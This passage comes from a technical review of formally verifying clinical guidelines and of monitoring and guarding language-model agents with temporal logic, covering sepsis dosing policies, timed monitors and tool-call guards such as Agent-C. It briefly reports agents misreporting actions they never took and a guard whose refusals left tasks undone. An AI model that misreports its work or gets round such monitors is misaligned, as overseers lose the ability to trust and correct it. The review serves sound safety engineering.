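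The physician process may choose any option that the guideline leaves open, and may reject a test result as outdated or unreliable, because nobody can list in advance what every physician would decide. SPIN turns each process into an automaton, combines the automata and searches all the resulting runs, so a rule that passes holds whatever the physician chooses.

Some checks concern the guideline's content. For pneumonia caught outside hospital, every run should include an antibiotic, which is written F antibiotic in LTL. Other checks concern a particular hospital. For example, staff at a hospital without a CT scanner may want to know whether the stroke guideline allows any route without a scan. SPIN tests whether a formula holds on all runs, so checking F ct will produce such a route as a counterexample, if one exists.

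Two of the published formulas are weaker than their descriptions. One is meant to keep diuretics from patients with hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver disease, because diuretics can worsen it. In the notation used here, the formula is encephalopathy → G ¬diuretics. Like many formulas in Greenman and colleagues' surveys, it lacks an outer G, so it applies only to patients who have encephalopathy at the start. G(encephalopathy → ¬diuretics) would also cover patients who develop it later.

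The other weak formula holds if some run satisfies G(leukopenia → F growth_factors), where leukopenia is a shortage of white blood cells. A run without leukopenia satisfies this vacuously, so the result is informative only if the patient already has leukopenia or the formula also requires F leukopenia.

GLARE checks schedules with a separate method, which records each timing constraint as a minimum and maximum time between two events and then calculates whether all the constraints can be met together. In a guideline for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, six cycles of 5 days' treatment and 23 days' rest take 6 × 28 = 168 days, which matches the stated total of 24 weeks. If the stated total had been 20 weeks, or 140 days, GLARE would have reported a contradiction. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of actions, which is manageable even for hundreds of actions.

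In *Making Model Checking Usable & Accessible for HIT Workflows*, presented at a 2024 meeting, Mercer, Pierson and Butler used SPIN to check a remote-monitoring workflow shared between patients at home, an AI system and clinicians. Their software translates the workflow diagram for SPIN and marks any faults on the diagram, so that medical staff can help correct them.

### Checking the choice of drugs

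A guideline could pass all of these checks and still recommend a poor treatment, because the models contain almost no medicine. Hommersom, Lucas and van Bommel (2008), in *Checking the Quality of Clinical Guidelines using Automated Reasoning Tools*, added nine statements in temporal logic about how the body and several drugs control blood glucose. They then tested steps of a type 2 diabetes guideline against three requirements:

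- The drugs must not have contradictory effects.
- They must bring glucose back to normal.
- No smaller set of the same drugs may be enough.

The check used two automatic tools, OTTER and MACE-2. OTTER, a theorem prover, assumes that a treatment fails and tries to derive a contradiction. MACE-2 searches for small examples in which all the given statements are true, so it can show that a conclusion does not follow from them.

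The guideline's third step combines a sulfonylurea, which makes the pancreas release more insulin, with a biguanide, which makes the liver release less glucose. OTTER proved in 62 steps that the combination works for patients whose insulin-producing cells are nearly exhausted. MACE-2 found that glucose might stay high with either drug alone, so the guideline's third step passed the check.

The fourth step is for patients whose cells are completely exhausted. One of its options, adding insulin to the oral drugs, failed the third requirement. OTTER could derive the same conclusion about glucose from insulin alone, so the oral drugs were unnecessary. Glucose might also fall too low, a danger that the guideline did not mention explicitly.

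This verdict depends heavily on what the nine statements leave out. Hommersom and colleagues note that taking tablets as well can reduce insulin injections from two a day to one, which many patients would value, but their model doesn't include this benefit. The fourth step also offers insulin alone, which would pass the test for unnecessary drugs. The result is therefore better treated as a point for the guideline panel to review than as proof of an error.

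Hommersom and colleagues had earlier checked the same guideline interactively in KIV. The proofs were more elegant, but they needed so much expert guidance that the method would have slowed down a panel while it was drafting. The researchers considered model checking less suitable here because general medical knowledge written in LTL is usually hard to turn into a compact automaton.

### From a decision process to a Markov chain

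Developers can put a learned dosing policy directly into the model. Gross (2026) did this for sepsis in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, using COOL-MC, a tool that links trained policies to the probabilistic model checker Storm.

Checking starts with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the possible next states for each action in each state. A small example from Gross's paper has four states: a start, an intermediate condition, survival and death.

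| State | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a0 | 70% intermediate, 30% survival |
| Start | a1 | 40% intermediate, 60% death |
| Intermediate | a0 | 80% survival, 20% death |

This process has no single probability of survival, because the probability depends on the action at the start. A policy specifies which action to take. If it always chooses the same action in the same state, deleting the rows of the table that it doesn't use leaves a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. If π(s) is the policy's action in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability Tr(s, π(s), s′), where Tr is the table of probabilities.

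The survival probability can then be calculated backwards, starting from the intermediate state, where it is 0.8. A policy that starts with a0 therefore has a survival probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, and one that starts with a1 has 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The PCTL requirement P≥0.8(F survived) holds for the a0 policy and fails for the a1 policy. Since these are the only two policies, 0.86 and 0.32 are also the highest and lowest possible survival probabilities. In larger models patients can return to earlier states, so Storm has to solve a system of equations with one unknown per state.

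COOL-MC builds the chain from the starting state. It queries the policy for its action there, adds the states that can follow, and repeats this for each new state. It leaves out states that the policy cannot reach, which can make a check possible when the full decision process is too large.

### The sepsis results

Gross used ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark that other researchers had built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. Nearly every one of its 717 states stands for a cluster of patients in similar condition, described by the cluster's average on 47 features such as blood pressure and lactate. Its 25 actions combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressor.

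| Question | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best survival under any policy | Pmax(F survived) | 0.8751 |
| Worst survival under any policy | Pmin(F survived) | 0.633 |
| Lowest achievable chance of severe organ failure | Pmin(F high_sofa) | 0.4428 |
| Survival under the trained policy | P=?(F survived) | 0.8751 |
| Survival without any fluid or vasopressor, trained policy | P=?(fl0_vp0 U survived) | 0.2159 |
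| Maximum fluid without vasopressor at some point, trained policy | P=?(F fl4_vp0) | 0.5414 |

The top three rows cover all possible policies, and they show that the choice of doses can change survival by about 24 percentage points in this model. Gross calls severe organ failure "largely unavoidable" because no policy brings its probability below 44%. Part of that figure must come from patients who already have severe organ failure when admitted, because the model draws each patient's starting state from the actual admissions.

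Gross first trained the neural network to copy an optimal policy that Storm had already calculated. In further training, a shield replaced every non-optimal action with an optimal one. The trained policy matched the optimal score of 0.8751, which confirms that the copying worked but does not show that a policy trained on patient records alone would do as well.

COOL-MC is designed to reduce the number of states, but it did not do so in this case. The trained policy could reach all 717 states, so the chain had as many states as the decision process, although the number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045.

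The most useful result came from combining the check with a test of which features drive the policy's choices. The test shuffles one feature's values among the states and measures how much the chosen actions change. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important feature in 93.4% of states. Removing it from the network's input also reduced survival more than removing any other feature.

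Gross suspects that the policy largely continues or adjusts the recent dose instead of responding to the patient. This does no harm in the benchmark, where past doses and the patient's condition are correlated, but it could be dangerous on a ward where the previous team gave too much fluid. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a feature can rank first without being the only one that matters, and a policy that ignored the other 46 would be unlikely to match the optimum to four decimal places. Still, the survival figure alone would not have revealed the problem.

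### How far this is from checking a guideline

Every query in the table is for the probability of an outcome or a treatment, and none comes from a guideline. No query could express the rule about early antibiotics in septic shock, because the model's only treatments are fluids and vasopressors. Adding antibiotics would not be enough, because the model moves in four-hour steps and would put a dose after 20 minutes in the same step as a dose after three hours.

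A model for the one-hour rule would need much shorter steps. It would also have to record how long the patient has been in shock, since COOL-MC handles only policies that depend on the current state. Tracking the first hour in 15-minute steps, from 0 to 60 minutes, would multiply the number of states by about five, and each further deadline would multiply it again.

Some recommendations would fit the existing model better. Gross mentions one suitable question, the probability that the policy withholds vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure, but does not report the answer. The query might be P=?(F(low_pressure ∧ no_vasopressor)). In the paper, "low" means the lowest quarter of the model's values, but a guideline check would need a clinical threshold, such as the mean pressure of 65 mmHg in the earlier sepsis rule. The model's pressure values are also averages over clusters, so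 a patient with dangerously low pressure could be in a state labelled normal.

The probabilities come from patients treated between 2001 and 2012, and intensive care has changed since then. They may also misrepresent cause and effect. If physicians gave the highest doses mainly to patients who were already likely to die, and the 47 features do not fully capture how ill those patients were, high doses will look more harmful in the model than they are. Gross warns against using the results to guide medical practice.

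### Why language-model agents are harder

COOL-MC can look up the sepsis policy's action in each of 717 states. For a language-model agent, the state is everything in its context, including the physician's request, the patient's notes and the results of earlier tool calls. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of just 1,000 tokens, too many to check one by one. Replies also vary between runs, and no data set records how a ward would respond to each reply.

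A language model can be checked like a dosing policy if it acts in a small enough environment. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, tested several models on simple tasks, such as crossing a frozen lake of 16 squares without falling into a hole. Their tool describes the current square in a prompt, converts the model's reply into a move and adds the squares that move could lead to to a Markov chain. The model has no memory of earlier moves, and the tool fixes the random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. The language models generally did worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning, but they were small models run locally, so the result is weak evidence about today's best models.

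The same procedure could probably run on the sepsis benchmark with one prompt for each state. It would verify a dosing table produced by one language model with one prompt template and one set of seeds. Rewording the prompt or updating the model would require a new check. The result also would not apply to an agent that reads free-text notes and remembers its earlier actions.

For such an agent, developers can model the surrounding workflow and treat the language model's output as a free choice, much as GLARE treats the physician's decisions. At every step, the modelled agent may call any tool that the software permits. Suppose the ordering tool rejects every antibiotic order until the record contains an allergy check. The rule (¬antibiotic_ordered) W allergy_checked then passes. Because the ordering tool enforces the rule, it also holds for the real agent whatever the language model writes,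 provided that the agent has no other way to place orders.

If the model lets the agent choose any action, it is impossible to prove that the agent will do something by a deadline. The agent may do nothing, so the septic shock rule fails on the path where it never orders an antibiotic. The developers could assume that the agent always orders promptly, but the hospital wants to find out whether it does. They could instead have conventional software monitor the deadline, such as a timer that pages a nurse if the record shows no antibiotic 40 minutes after onset. A model checker that supports clocks can prove that the page goes out in time, but not that the nurse gives the drug.

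A workflow model also hides differences between actions. "Antibiotic ordered" is true of the right drug, the wrong drug and ten times the right dose, unless the developers include drug and dose in the model. If they build the model from logs of past runs instead of from the tools' permissions, it may lack actions that the agent can take but has not yet taken, so a rule that passes on the model could still fail on the ward.

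In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. They found no system that gives formal guarantees for an agent's plan over a whole task.

Checking one plan at a time is more manageable because a written plan is short and finite, even when the agent's possible behavior is not. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, 2026) converts an agent's plan into a finite set of states and checks it against CTL rules before the agent calls any tool. If a rule fails, the agent gets the counterexample and can repair the plan. Each check covers only one plan, so if an unexpected lactate result leads the agent to change the plan partway through, the new plan needs its own check.

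## Monitoring an agent while it acts

A monitor checks only the events that actually occur, so it does not have to start again each time the agent changes its plan. Because it needs no model of the agent, it also works on a commercial product whose internals the hospital cannot inspect. However, it detects a violation only once the violation has happened or become unavoidable.

### Two ways to build a monitor

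One way to monitor an agent is to turn the formula into an automaton and run it on the entries in a real patient's record. For the rule (¬antibiotic) W culture, the monitor can reuse the three-state automaton that the model checker ran alongside the sepsis workflow. Software labels each state in advance by working out which states can follow it. The rule is permanently satisfied in "culture seen", because no entry leads from there to "violated", and permanently broken in "violated", because no entry leads out of it. In "no culture yet", later entries can still satisfy or violate the rule.

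The other way is progression, in which the monitor rewrites the formula after each entry so that only the part still to be checked remains. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, give rewriting rules for every operator. The main ones work like this:

- A basic proposition becomes "true" or "false", depending on the entry.
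- F antibiotic becomes "true" if the entry is an antibiotic, and otherwise stays as it is.
- G φ stays in force, and the monitor adds whatever φ still requires after this entry. If φ has become false, so has the whole formula.

The rule G(suspected → F antibiotic) requires an antibiotic at or after every point where sepsis is suspected. When a clinician suspects sepsis, the monitor must check both the original rule and F antibiotic. A later dose satisfies F antibiotic, leaving only the original rule. After each entry, the monitor also tests whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy what remains, and whether any could violate it.

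Most of the computing for an automaton happens before the first patient arrives, and the number of states can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Progression can start immediately, but each step takes longer, and the formula can double in size with every entry. Winkler and colleagues compared the methods on 3,637 pairs of a rule set and a trace, taken from public logs of work processes, with a limit of three minutes per pair. The automata finished 2,621 pairs and progression finished 3,535. A combined method, which started with progression and switched to the automaton once it was ready, finished 3,577. When both automata and progression finished, the automaton was typically about twice as fast.

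Every method had a median time of under 0.2 seconds for a whole trace, fast enough for deadlines measured in minutes. The automata nearly always failed during construction, and each rule set joined many rules into one large formula. A hospital could avoid most of this difficulty by giving each rule its own small monitor.

### A one-hour deadline, event by event

For a rule with a deadline, the monitor must also track the time left. Let R be the septic shock rule in its simple form, G(onset → F[0,60min] antibiotic). Suppose a patient goes into septic shock at minute 0, has a blood culture at minute 20 and gets an antibiotic at minute 75.

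| Minute | Entry | What remains to be checked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | onset of septic shock | R, and an antibiotic within 60 minutes | undecided |
| 20 | blood culture taken | R, and an antibiotic within 40 minutes | undecided |
| 75 | antibiotic given | nothing, because the formula is now false | violated |

The culture is not an antibiotic, so the monitor only subtracts the 20 minutes that have passed, leaving 40. The next entry, the dose at minute 75, comes 55 minutes later, after the deadline, so it cannot undo the violation.

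The deadline passed at minute 60, but the record has no entry for that moment, so a monitor that runs only when an entry arrives reports the violation 15 minutes late. In the most serious case, where the agent forgot the antibiotic and made no further tool calls, the verdict would have stayed "undecided" and the monitor would have raised no alert until another entry arrived.

The monitor therefore needs a clock. When the onset arrives, the monitor can set a timer for just after the deadline, since a dose at exactly 60 minutes still satisfies the rule. Where nurses chart to the minute, the timer should fire at minute 61. When it fires, the monitor adds an entry to the trace that contains only the time. A second timer can send a reminder at, say, minute 45. The verdict is still "undecided" then, but the reminder probably helps the patient more than any later verdict, because the dose can still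 be on time.

### When a verdict is final

The three verdicts depend on what could still happen:

- **Satisfied** means that the trace satisfies the formula however it continues.
- **Violated** means that the trace violates the formula however it continues.
- **Undecided** means that some continuations satisfy the formula and others violate it.

The formula F antibiotic, which requires that an antibiotic is eventually given, is satisfied as soon as a dose appears in the trace. While the trace is unfinished, a monitor can never report a violation, however long the patient has waited, because the next entry could be the dose. With F[0,60min] antibiotic, a monitor can report a violation once the hour has passed without a dose, because no later entry can fall within that hour.

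Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, work out which timed formulas have this property. They ask whether a monitor exists that never gives a false verdict and that detects every violation after a finite number of events. They then ask the same about satisfaction. Applied to clinical rules, their examples give these answers:

| Formula | Can a monitor detect every violation? | Can it detect every satisfaction? |
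|---|---|---|
| F antibiotic | no | yes |
| F[0,60min] antibiotic | yes | yes |
| G(critical_potassium → F repeat_potassium) | no | no |
| G(critical_potassium → F[0,2h] repeat_potassium) | yes | no |

A monitor can never determine whether the third formula is satisfied or violated, though the formula looks like a sensible safety rule. It cannot confirm satisfaction because, even after a repeat test, the next potassium result may be critical too. It cannot confirm a violation because a missing test may still come. Adding the two-hour limit makes every violation detectable. The monitor still cannot report the whole formula satisfied while the patient is on the ward, so a useful display would show the verdict for each critical result separately.

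Amara and colleagues also give a test that a specification writer can apply by reading the formula. The writer first moves every negation inwards, so that ¬F φ becomes G ¬φ, and then looks only at the operators without an upper time limit. A monitor can detect every violation if these are all G, and every satisfaction if they are all F or "until". Operators with an upper limit and "next" can appear anywhere.

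A formula that mixes unlimited G and F operators may have neither guarantee. An example is

G(critical_potassium → F[0,2h](repeat_potassium ∧ F reviewed)),

which requires a repeat test within two hours and a clinician's review of the result at some later time. A monitor can detect a late test. If the test is on time but nobody reviews it, the verdict stays at "undecided". Some researchers would still call this formula monitorable, because under their definition it is enough that a verdict always remains possible. Amara and colleagues require that the verdict actually arrives, which is closer to what a hospital needs. Here the remedy is to put a time limit on the review.

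Their proofs assume that a trace never ends and that its timestamps grow without limit, so an entry later than the deadline eventually arrives. A ward's log may never get such an entry, because a crashed agent logs nothing, so the timer entries supply the missing events.

Hospital records also end, and at that point every LTLf formula is either true or false. Winkler and colleagues use this to divide "undecided" into two verdicts, according to what the answer would be if the trace ended now. Before the first dose, F antibiotic is "currently violated". For a patient who has had no penicillin, G ¬penicillin is "currently satisfied". When a patient moves to another ward, the currently violated rules list what the new team still has to do.

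### Verdicts before any single rule is broken

A monitor that considers every continuation can sometimes report a violation before any single rule is broken. Suppose an agent treating a stroke patient has two rules. The patient must get thrombolysis, F thrombolysis, and must not get it after heparin, G(heparin → G ¬thrombolysis). If the patient gets heparin first, neither rule is broken yet, because thrombolysis could still be given but hasn't been. But no continuation can satisfy both rules, so the monitor can report a violation as soon as the patient gets heparin.

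A single monitor for both rules reports the violation when the heparin is recorded, while two separate monitors would both remain undecided. A reasonable compromise might be to combine only the rules that mention the same drugs or tests.

Winkler and colleagues extend progression to formulas with numeric quantities, such as a running total. Suppose a trial protocol requires a patient's cumulative dose to reach exactly 300 mg at some point. Because the total can only rise, it can never equal 300 mg once it has gone from 250 mg to 350 mg, and the monitor can report a violation at once. A simpler program that checked only the trace so far would keep checking for a total of 300 mg.

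No program can give such early verdicts for every formula with arithmetic. But progression always finishes when a formula only compares measured values with each other or with fixed numbers, as this one does. Progression finished 32 of 36 test cases with arithmetic, and the automaton method finished 19.

*Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) adds facts from a database. In its example, an agent watches offers for a concert and always keeps the cheapest ticket seen so far. The agent's owner wants to know whether it will end up with a particular ticket that costs 100 euros. Once the agent has bookmarked a cheaper ticket, it will never go back, so the monitor reports the violation immediately instead of waiting for the run to end.

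A clinical monitor could look up a drug's class or maximum dose in the same way, but Gianola and colleagues assume that the stored facts about an item never change. That suits a drug's ingredients but not a patient's weight or allergies, which would have to enter the trace as events. Gianola and colleagues prove that the monitor can always be built for several classes of formulas, including ones that combine simple look-ups with comparisons of numbers. They have run only preliminary experiments with their prototype software.

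### What the log has to contain

Sheffler (2025), in *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems*, shows how a monitor can receive events from a language-model agent. Google's Agent Development Kit lets developers attach their own code before and after each tool call. Sheffler's monitor uses the code that runs before each call to record which tool the agent is about to use and to move time forward by one step.

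Time therefore advances only when the agent acts. The monitor can express "the next call must be X", but not "within 60 minutes", and it cannot detect that an expected call never came if the agent makes no further calls. The tool's name is also too little information for most clinical rules. A hospital's log would need at least the following:

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| arguments of the call, such as drug, dose and route | an order for any drug could count as an antibiotic |
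| result of the call | an order that the pharmacy system rejected counts as placed |
| time of the event and time the entry arrived | a late entry looks the same as late care |
| patient identity | a dose for one patient meets the deadline of another |
| order number | one dose can settle two orders for the same drug |

A monitor that records tool calls only before they run will miss their results and treat a failed order as successful. The monitor also needs the medication administration record, vital signs and clinicians' notes, because tool calls show what the agent attempted but not what happened to the patient.

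The software around the agent should log each tool call as it happens, rather than leaving the log to the agent, because a language model can state in its summary that it ordered a culture when it made no such call. But a log of tool calls misses errors that occur only in text. If the agent tells a physician that a culture was negative when the laboratory reported bacteria, every tool call may still be correct. Sheffler acknowledges that temporal rules over tool calls cannot catch such errors.

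### Late, missing and wrong entries

The theory of final verdicts assumes that entries arrive promptly and in order. Suppose a nurse starts the antibiotic at minute 50 but charts it at minute 70. The timer fires at minute 61, and the monitor reports a violation. The entry at minute 70 then shows that the dose was on time. A monitor built exactly to Amara and colleagues' design would keep the false violation because it never withdraws a verdict.

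A hospital can make the monitor wait before it issues a final verdict. A grace period of 20 minutes would give the late entry time to arrive, but it would also delay every true report of a missed dose by 20 minutes. Alternatively, the monitor can issue a provisional verdict, keep a copy of its earlier state, and replay the entries in the right order when a late one arrives. The choice can depend on the use. A reminder to the nurse should go out on the data available, since a needless reminder does little harm, while a verdict that enters the agent's safety record can wait.

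Missing entries can cause false alarms or hide violations, depending on the formula. If the record loses an antibiotic entry, timely care appears to violate F[0,60min] antibiotic, and the staff will probably notice the false alarm. A missing penicillin entry for a patient with an allergy hides a violation of G ¬penicillin, and no alarm prompts anyone to check. A verdict that a prohibition was followed is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the monitor would have received an entry for any violation. One solution is for each data source to send a short signal every minute, even when it has nothing to report, so that the monitor can report "no data" instead of a verdict if the signals stop.

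Entries can also be wrong. If an infusion pump's clock runs 15 minutes slow, a dose given at minute 70 is recorded at minute 55, and the late dose passes the check. Recording when each entry arrives helps expose this error, because all of that pump's entries will seem to arrive about 15 minutes late, while a nurse who occasionally charts late produces a much less regular pattern. An entry under the wrong patient's name is worse, since it can create a false alarm for one patient and hide a real violation for another.

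### A monitor for a ward robot

Franchini and colleagues take some of these problems into account in their design for a ward robot. When a blood-pressure reading is due, the robot drives to the patient, checks with its camera that the patient is there and starts the cuff. An onboard monitor then processes the data in three stages. First, a prediction model forecasts the patient's vital signs. Next, a checker evaluates the STL formulas. Finally, conformal prediction, the statistical method described earlier for accepting or withholding translations, puts an interval around each forecast to show its uncertainty. The forecasts can give early warnings between readings, but the final verdicts are based on measured values and scheduled events.

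Each alert identifies which rule, and which part of its formula, the patient's data violated. It also attributes the problem to the patient's condition, the equipment, or tampering. The alert gives separate numbers for the violation's severity, measured by the formula's robustness, and the monitor's confidence that the violation is real. This separation is useful because an ordinary anomaly detector could give the same score to a pressure slightly above target from a well-fitted cuff and an extreme value from a loose one, even though the first calls for a clinical decision and the second for a new reading.

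Franchini and colleagues illustrate the design with an invented day. It is not an experiment, and nobody has deployed the system.

| Time | Event | Severity score | Confidence | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | pill dispenser opened | +18 | 0.97 | normal |
| 08:55 | systolic pressure 152 mmHg | −12 | 0.94 | patient |
| 15:00 | pressure measurement cut short | −21 | 0.71 | equipment |
| 21:00 | dispenser opened on schedule | +15 | 0.96 | normal |
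| 21:02 | dispenser opened again | −8 | 0.42 | tampering |

The equipment alert shows why it helps to read the devices' status as well as their measurements. The cuff's software became inactive partway through the task, so the monitor attributes the failed reading to the device, not the patient. But the pathway still requires five readings that day, and the monitor cannot determine whether the patient will have them until the day ends or no time remains to take them.

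For the entry at 21:02, Franchini and colleagues write that the second opening breaks two rules, the limit of two pills in 24 hours and the requirement that blood pressure fall after each pill. The first violation is plausible, because 21:02 is the third opening since 07:00 and the counter passes its limit at once. The second is harder to accept, because blood pressure may fall one to three hours after the pill, so the response rule is undecided until the window from 22:02 to 00:02 closes.

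The response rule might not detect a false opening even after midnight. The window for the scheduled 21:00 pill runs from 22:00 to 00:00 and overlaps almost completely with the window for the other opening. A reading at 23:00 that shows a fall in pressure can satisfy the rule for both openings, although the patient may have taken only one pill. The rule could detect the false opening only if the pressure also failed to fall after the real pill, so in this example the dose counter has to detect the problem alone.

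The morning entries have a similar gap. The table marks the 07:00 pill as normal immediately, although its effect cannot be judged before 08:00. The high reading at 08:55 violates the target range, but there may still be 65 minutes left to satisfy the response rule. With only one line per event, the table doesn't show which rules are still undecided. Listing those rules with their deadlines would show a nurse what to watch for.

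The confidence scores need more work before anyone relies on them. Franchini and colleagues give no formula for them, and it is unclear how an interval around a blood pressure forecast would produce a confidence score for a dispenser opening. They also acknowledge that the statistical guarantee depends on new data resembling the old, an assumption that often fails around clinical events, when an alert is most needed. Sorting the three alerts by confidence would put the possible double dose last, just as sorting by severity does, though even a low-confidence alert about a drug should prompt someone to go and check.

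### Tests on language-model agents

Sheffler tested his monitor on a demonstration with three cooperating agents. One answers questions about the weather, one greets the user and one says goodbye. Under the main rule, when the weather agent hands control to the greeting agent, the next tool call must be the greeting and the one after that must hand control back.

The monitor found no violations in ten runs when all three agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sheffler switched the greeting and farewell agents to a small Llama 3.2 model that runs on a laptop, the monitor found violations in three of ten runs. In a typical failure, the greeting agent greeted the user and then passed control to itself instead of back to the weather agent. The monitor detected the error without interpreting any of the text.

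These numbers are a poor guide to how often an agent fails, because an agent that failed in one run out of five would still complete ten runs without a failure about 11% of the time. The models are also old, and the task is far easier than clinical work. The rule is stricter than most clinical rules should be, because a harmless extra call between the greeting and the return would count as a violation. Sheffler suggests rerunning the same rules whenever developers change the model or its instructions. This seems more useful for hospitals, since an update can alter an agent's behaviour even when its tools stay the same.

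The wider evidence is also thin. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on language-model agents, but its guarantees cover only single actions or a few steps ahead. Of the 38 studies in their 2026 survey, 13 use temporal logic, eight check the agent while it runs, and only three do both. They class none of the eight as a system that only observes and reports, so the survey's discussion of runtime checks is mostly about systems that intervene.

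The survey's most favourable figure, a 65.37% reduction in unsafe actions, comes from a single study of household agents. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their nine main findings, each of which rests on one or two studies in a narrow field. Their coverage is also incomplete. When they repeated the search in September, three reviewers agreed that 11 studies not among the 38 met the criteria.

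None of the monitors described in this section has a published test against a clinical guideline. Sheffler's demonstration is about the weather, and Gianola and colleagues' main example is about concert tickets. Winkler and colleagues used real process logs, but software had derived the rules from those logs, so the rules described what people usually did, not what a guideline recommends. Franchini and colleagues designed their monitor for a ward but have not tested it on patient data.

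A hospital could first test a monitor without risk to patients by replaying old records through it. The replay would have to enter each record at the time it originally reached the system, not the time of the event it describes. Otherwise the antibiotic given at minute 50 but charted at minute 70 would appear at minute 50, and the test would miss the false alarms that late charting causes. Clinicians could then review a sample of the alerts and some cases with no alert, and measure how much time each true alert would have left for someone to act.

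## Blocking or correcting an action before it takes effect

Suppose an agent orders a CT scan with contrast dye for a patient who has had no recent kidney test. The earlier contrast rule, G(contrast → O[0,48h] creatinine), forbids this. A monitor would report the violation after the patient had received the dye, whereas a guard receives the order before it is carried out and can stop it.

### From proposal to verdict

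The guard adds the proposed action to a copy of the trace and checks the copy as a monitor would. If the verdict is "satisfied" or "undecided", the guard allows the action. If the verdict is "violated", the guard can block the action and give a reason, such as "no creatinine result in the last 48 hours", so the agent can order the test and try again. It can also substitute a permitted action or escalate the decision to a clinician.

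Substituting another action takes the most medical knowledge. For example, the same scan without contrast would satisfy the formula but might not show the clot the physician is looking for.

If a guard only refuses an action, the agent may not complete its task. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a request for a business-class flight that the travel policy did not allow. The agent should have booked economy. AgentSpec, an existing guard, refused the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in five runs the agent booked no flight.

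The contrast rule applies to the injection, but the guard checks the order. If the creatinine result is 47 hours old when the agent places the order and the scan takes place three hours later, the order passes but the injection breaks the rule. The guard should therefore check how old the result will be at the scheduled time of the scan, or the injection should have its own check.

### Where the guard can sit

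The simplest place for a check is inside the tool, as a precondition. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, give the example of a tool that cancels an airline ticket only after confirming that the ticket belongs to the user. A hospital's ordering tool could similarly look up the latest creatinine result before accepting an order, as the earlier tool did when it rejected antibiotic orders without an allergy check.

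Constrained generation acts earlier, while the language model is still writing the tool call. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero. This requires access to those probabilities, which commercial providers do not fully expose.

Shielding a reinforcement learning policy is easier than guarding a language-model agent, because a learned policy usually chooses from a short list of actions. For a dosing policy with 25 possible doses, the shield needs only a table of which doses are unsafe in each state, and it blocks or replaces those. The shield in Gross's sepsis study was stricter and replaced every non-optimal dose. A language-model agent can write any order, so its guard has to check each call when the agent makes it.

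### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, combine constrained generation with temporal rules in a system called Agent-C. Its language has five main predicates. Before and After require one call to precede or follow another, Seq requires two calls to occur in order, Forall restricts every call to a tool, and Exists requires at least one. The contrast rule, without its time limit, would be

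Before(contrast(patient = p), True, creatinine(patient = q), p == q).

"True" means that the rule applies to every contrast call, and the last part requires the two patients to match. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic:

∀t (tool(t) = contrast → ∃t′ < t (tool(t′) = creatinine ∧ patient(t′) = patient(t))).

Agent-C then gives a solver this formula, the trace so far and the proposed call, and the solver looks for a complete trace that fits all three. If the solver finds one, Agent-C allows the call. If it finds none, or has no answer after two minutes, Agent-C rejects the call and the model has to produce another.

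In these formulas, t is a position in the trace, so Agent-C has no operator for "within 48 hours". But its rules can use stored data, and a developer could supply a function that returns the age of the latest creatinine result. That would cover time limits on past events. The After operator has no time limit, so the one-hour antibiotic rule would need something else.

Agent-C can rewind the text to the start of the rejected call with open-weight models, but it has to prompt commercial models again from the beginning. On one small model, prompting again lowered the share of retail tasks completed from 42% to 37%.

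Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. They measured conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and utility, the share in which it also completed the task.

| Tasks | Model | Conformance, without → with Agent-C | Utility, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
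| Retail | GPT-5 | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| Retail | Qwen3-32B | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

They also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the user pushes for something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in only 24% of them without a guard, and in all of them with Agent-C.

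A second language model acting as judge did much worse. Qwen3-32B conformed in 77% of ordinary retail tasks when the judge model DynaGuard checked its calls, but it completed under 10% of the tasks, fewer than it completed with no guard.

The 100% score follows largely from the design, since Agent-C lets through only tool calls that pass the check. The score measures whether those calls comply with the policy as the researchers encoded it, so neither a mistake in the encoding nor a false statement to the user would lower it. The accompanying proof applies only to runs that end safely, but a run can also end in an error state with required calls still pending.

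An agent can also follow every rule and still get little done. On the airline tasks, both commercial models followed every rule but failed more than half the time. A clinical agent could likewise obey every prohibition without treating the patient.

### Actions the agent leaves out

A guard can block contrast dye that an agent proposes before a kidney test, but it cannot make the agent propose an antibiotic it has omitted. A monitor can detect every breach of the one-hour antibiotic deadline, but a guard cannot prevent these breaches, because the deadline passes without any action for the guard to block.

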